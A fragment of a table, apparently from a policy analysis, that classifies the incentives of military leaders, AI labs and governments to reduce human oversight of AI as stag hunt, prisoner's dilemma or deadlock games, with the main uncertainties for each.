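| Military command | Stag hunt if leaders fear escalation more than they value moving first, otherwise prisoner's dilemma | A mistake could start a war that harms both sides, but holding back alone is dangerous | The risk of accidental escalation, and whether states can verify each other's restraint |
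| AI research | Prisoner's dilemma while labs think the risk is low, stag hunt once they think it is high | Less supervision could give a lab a lead, but loss of control could harm every lab | How much time labs save by dropping review, how much risk this adds, and whether rivals would match restraint |
| Government services | Usually deadlock among governments | Governments save money and seldom lose citizens to faster rivals, while their own citizens bear most errors | How often officials correct AI decisions, and whether citizens would accept slower services to keep human review |
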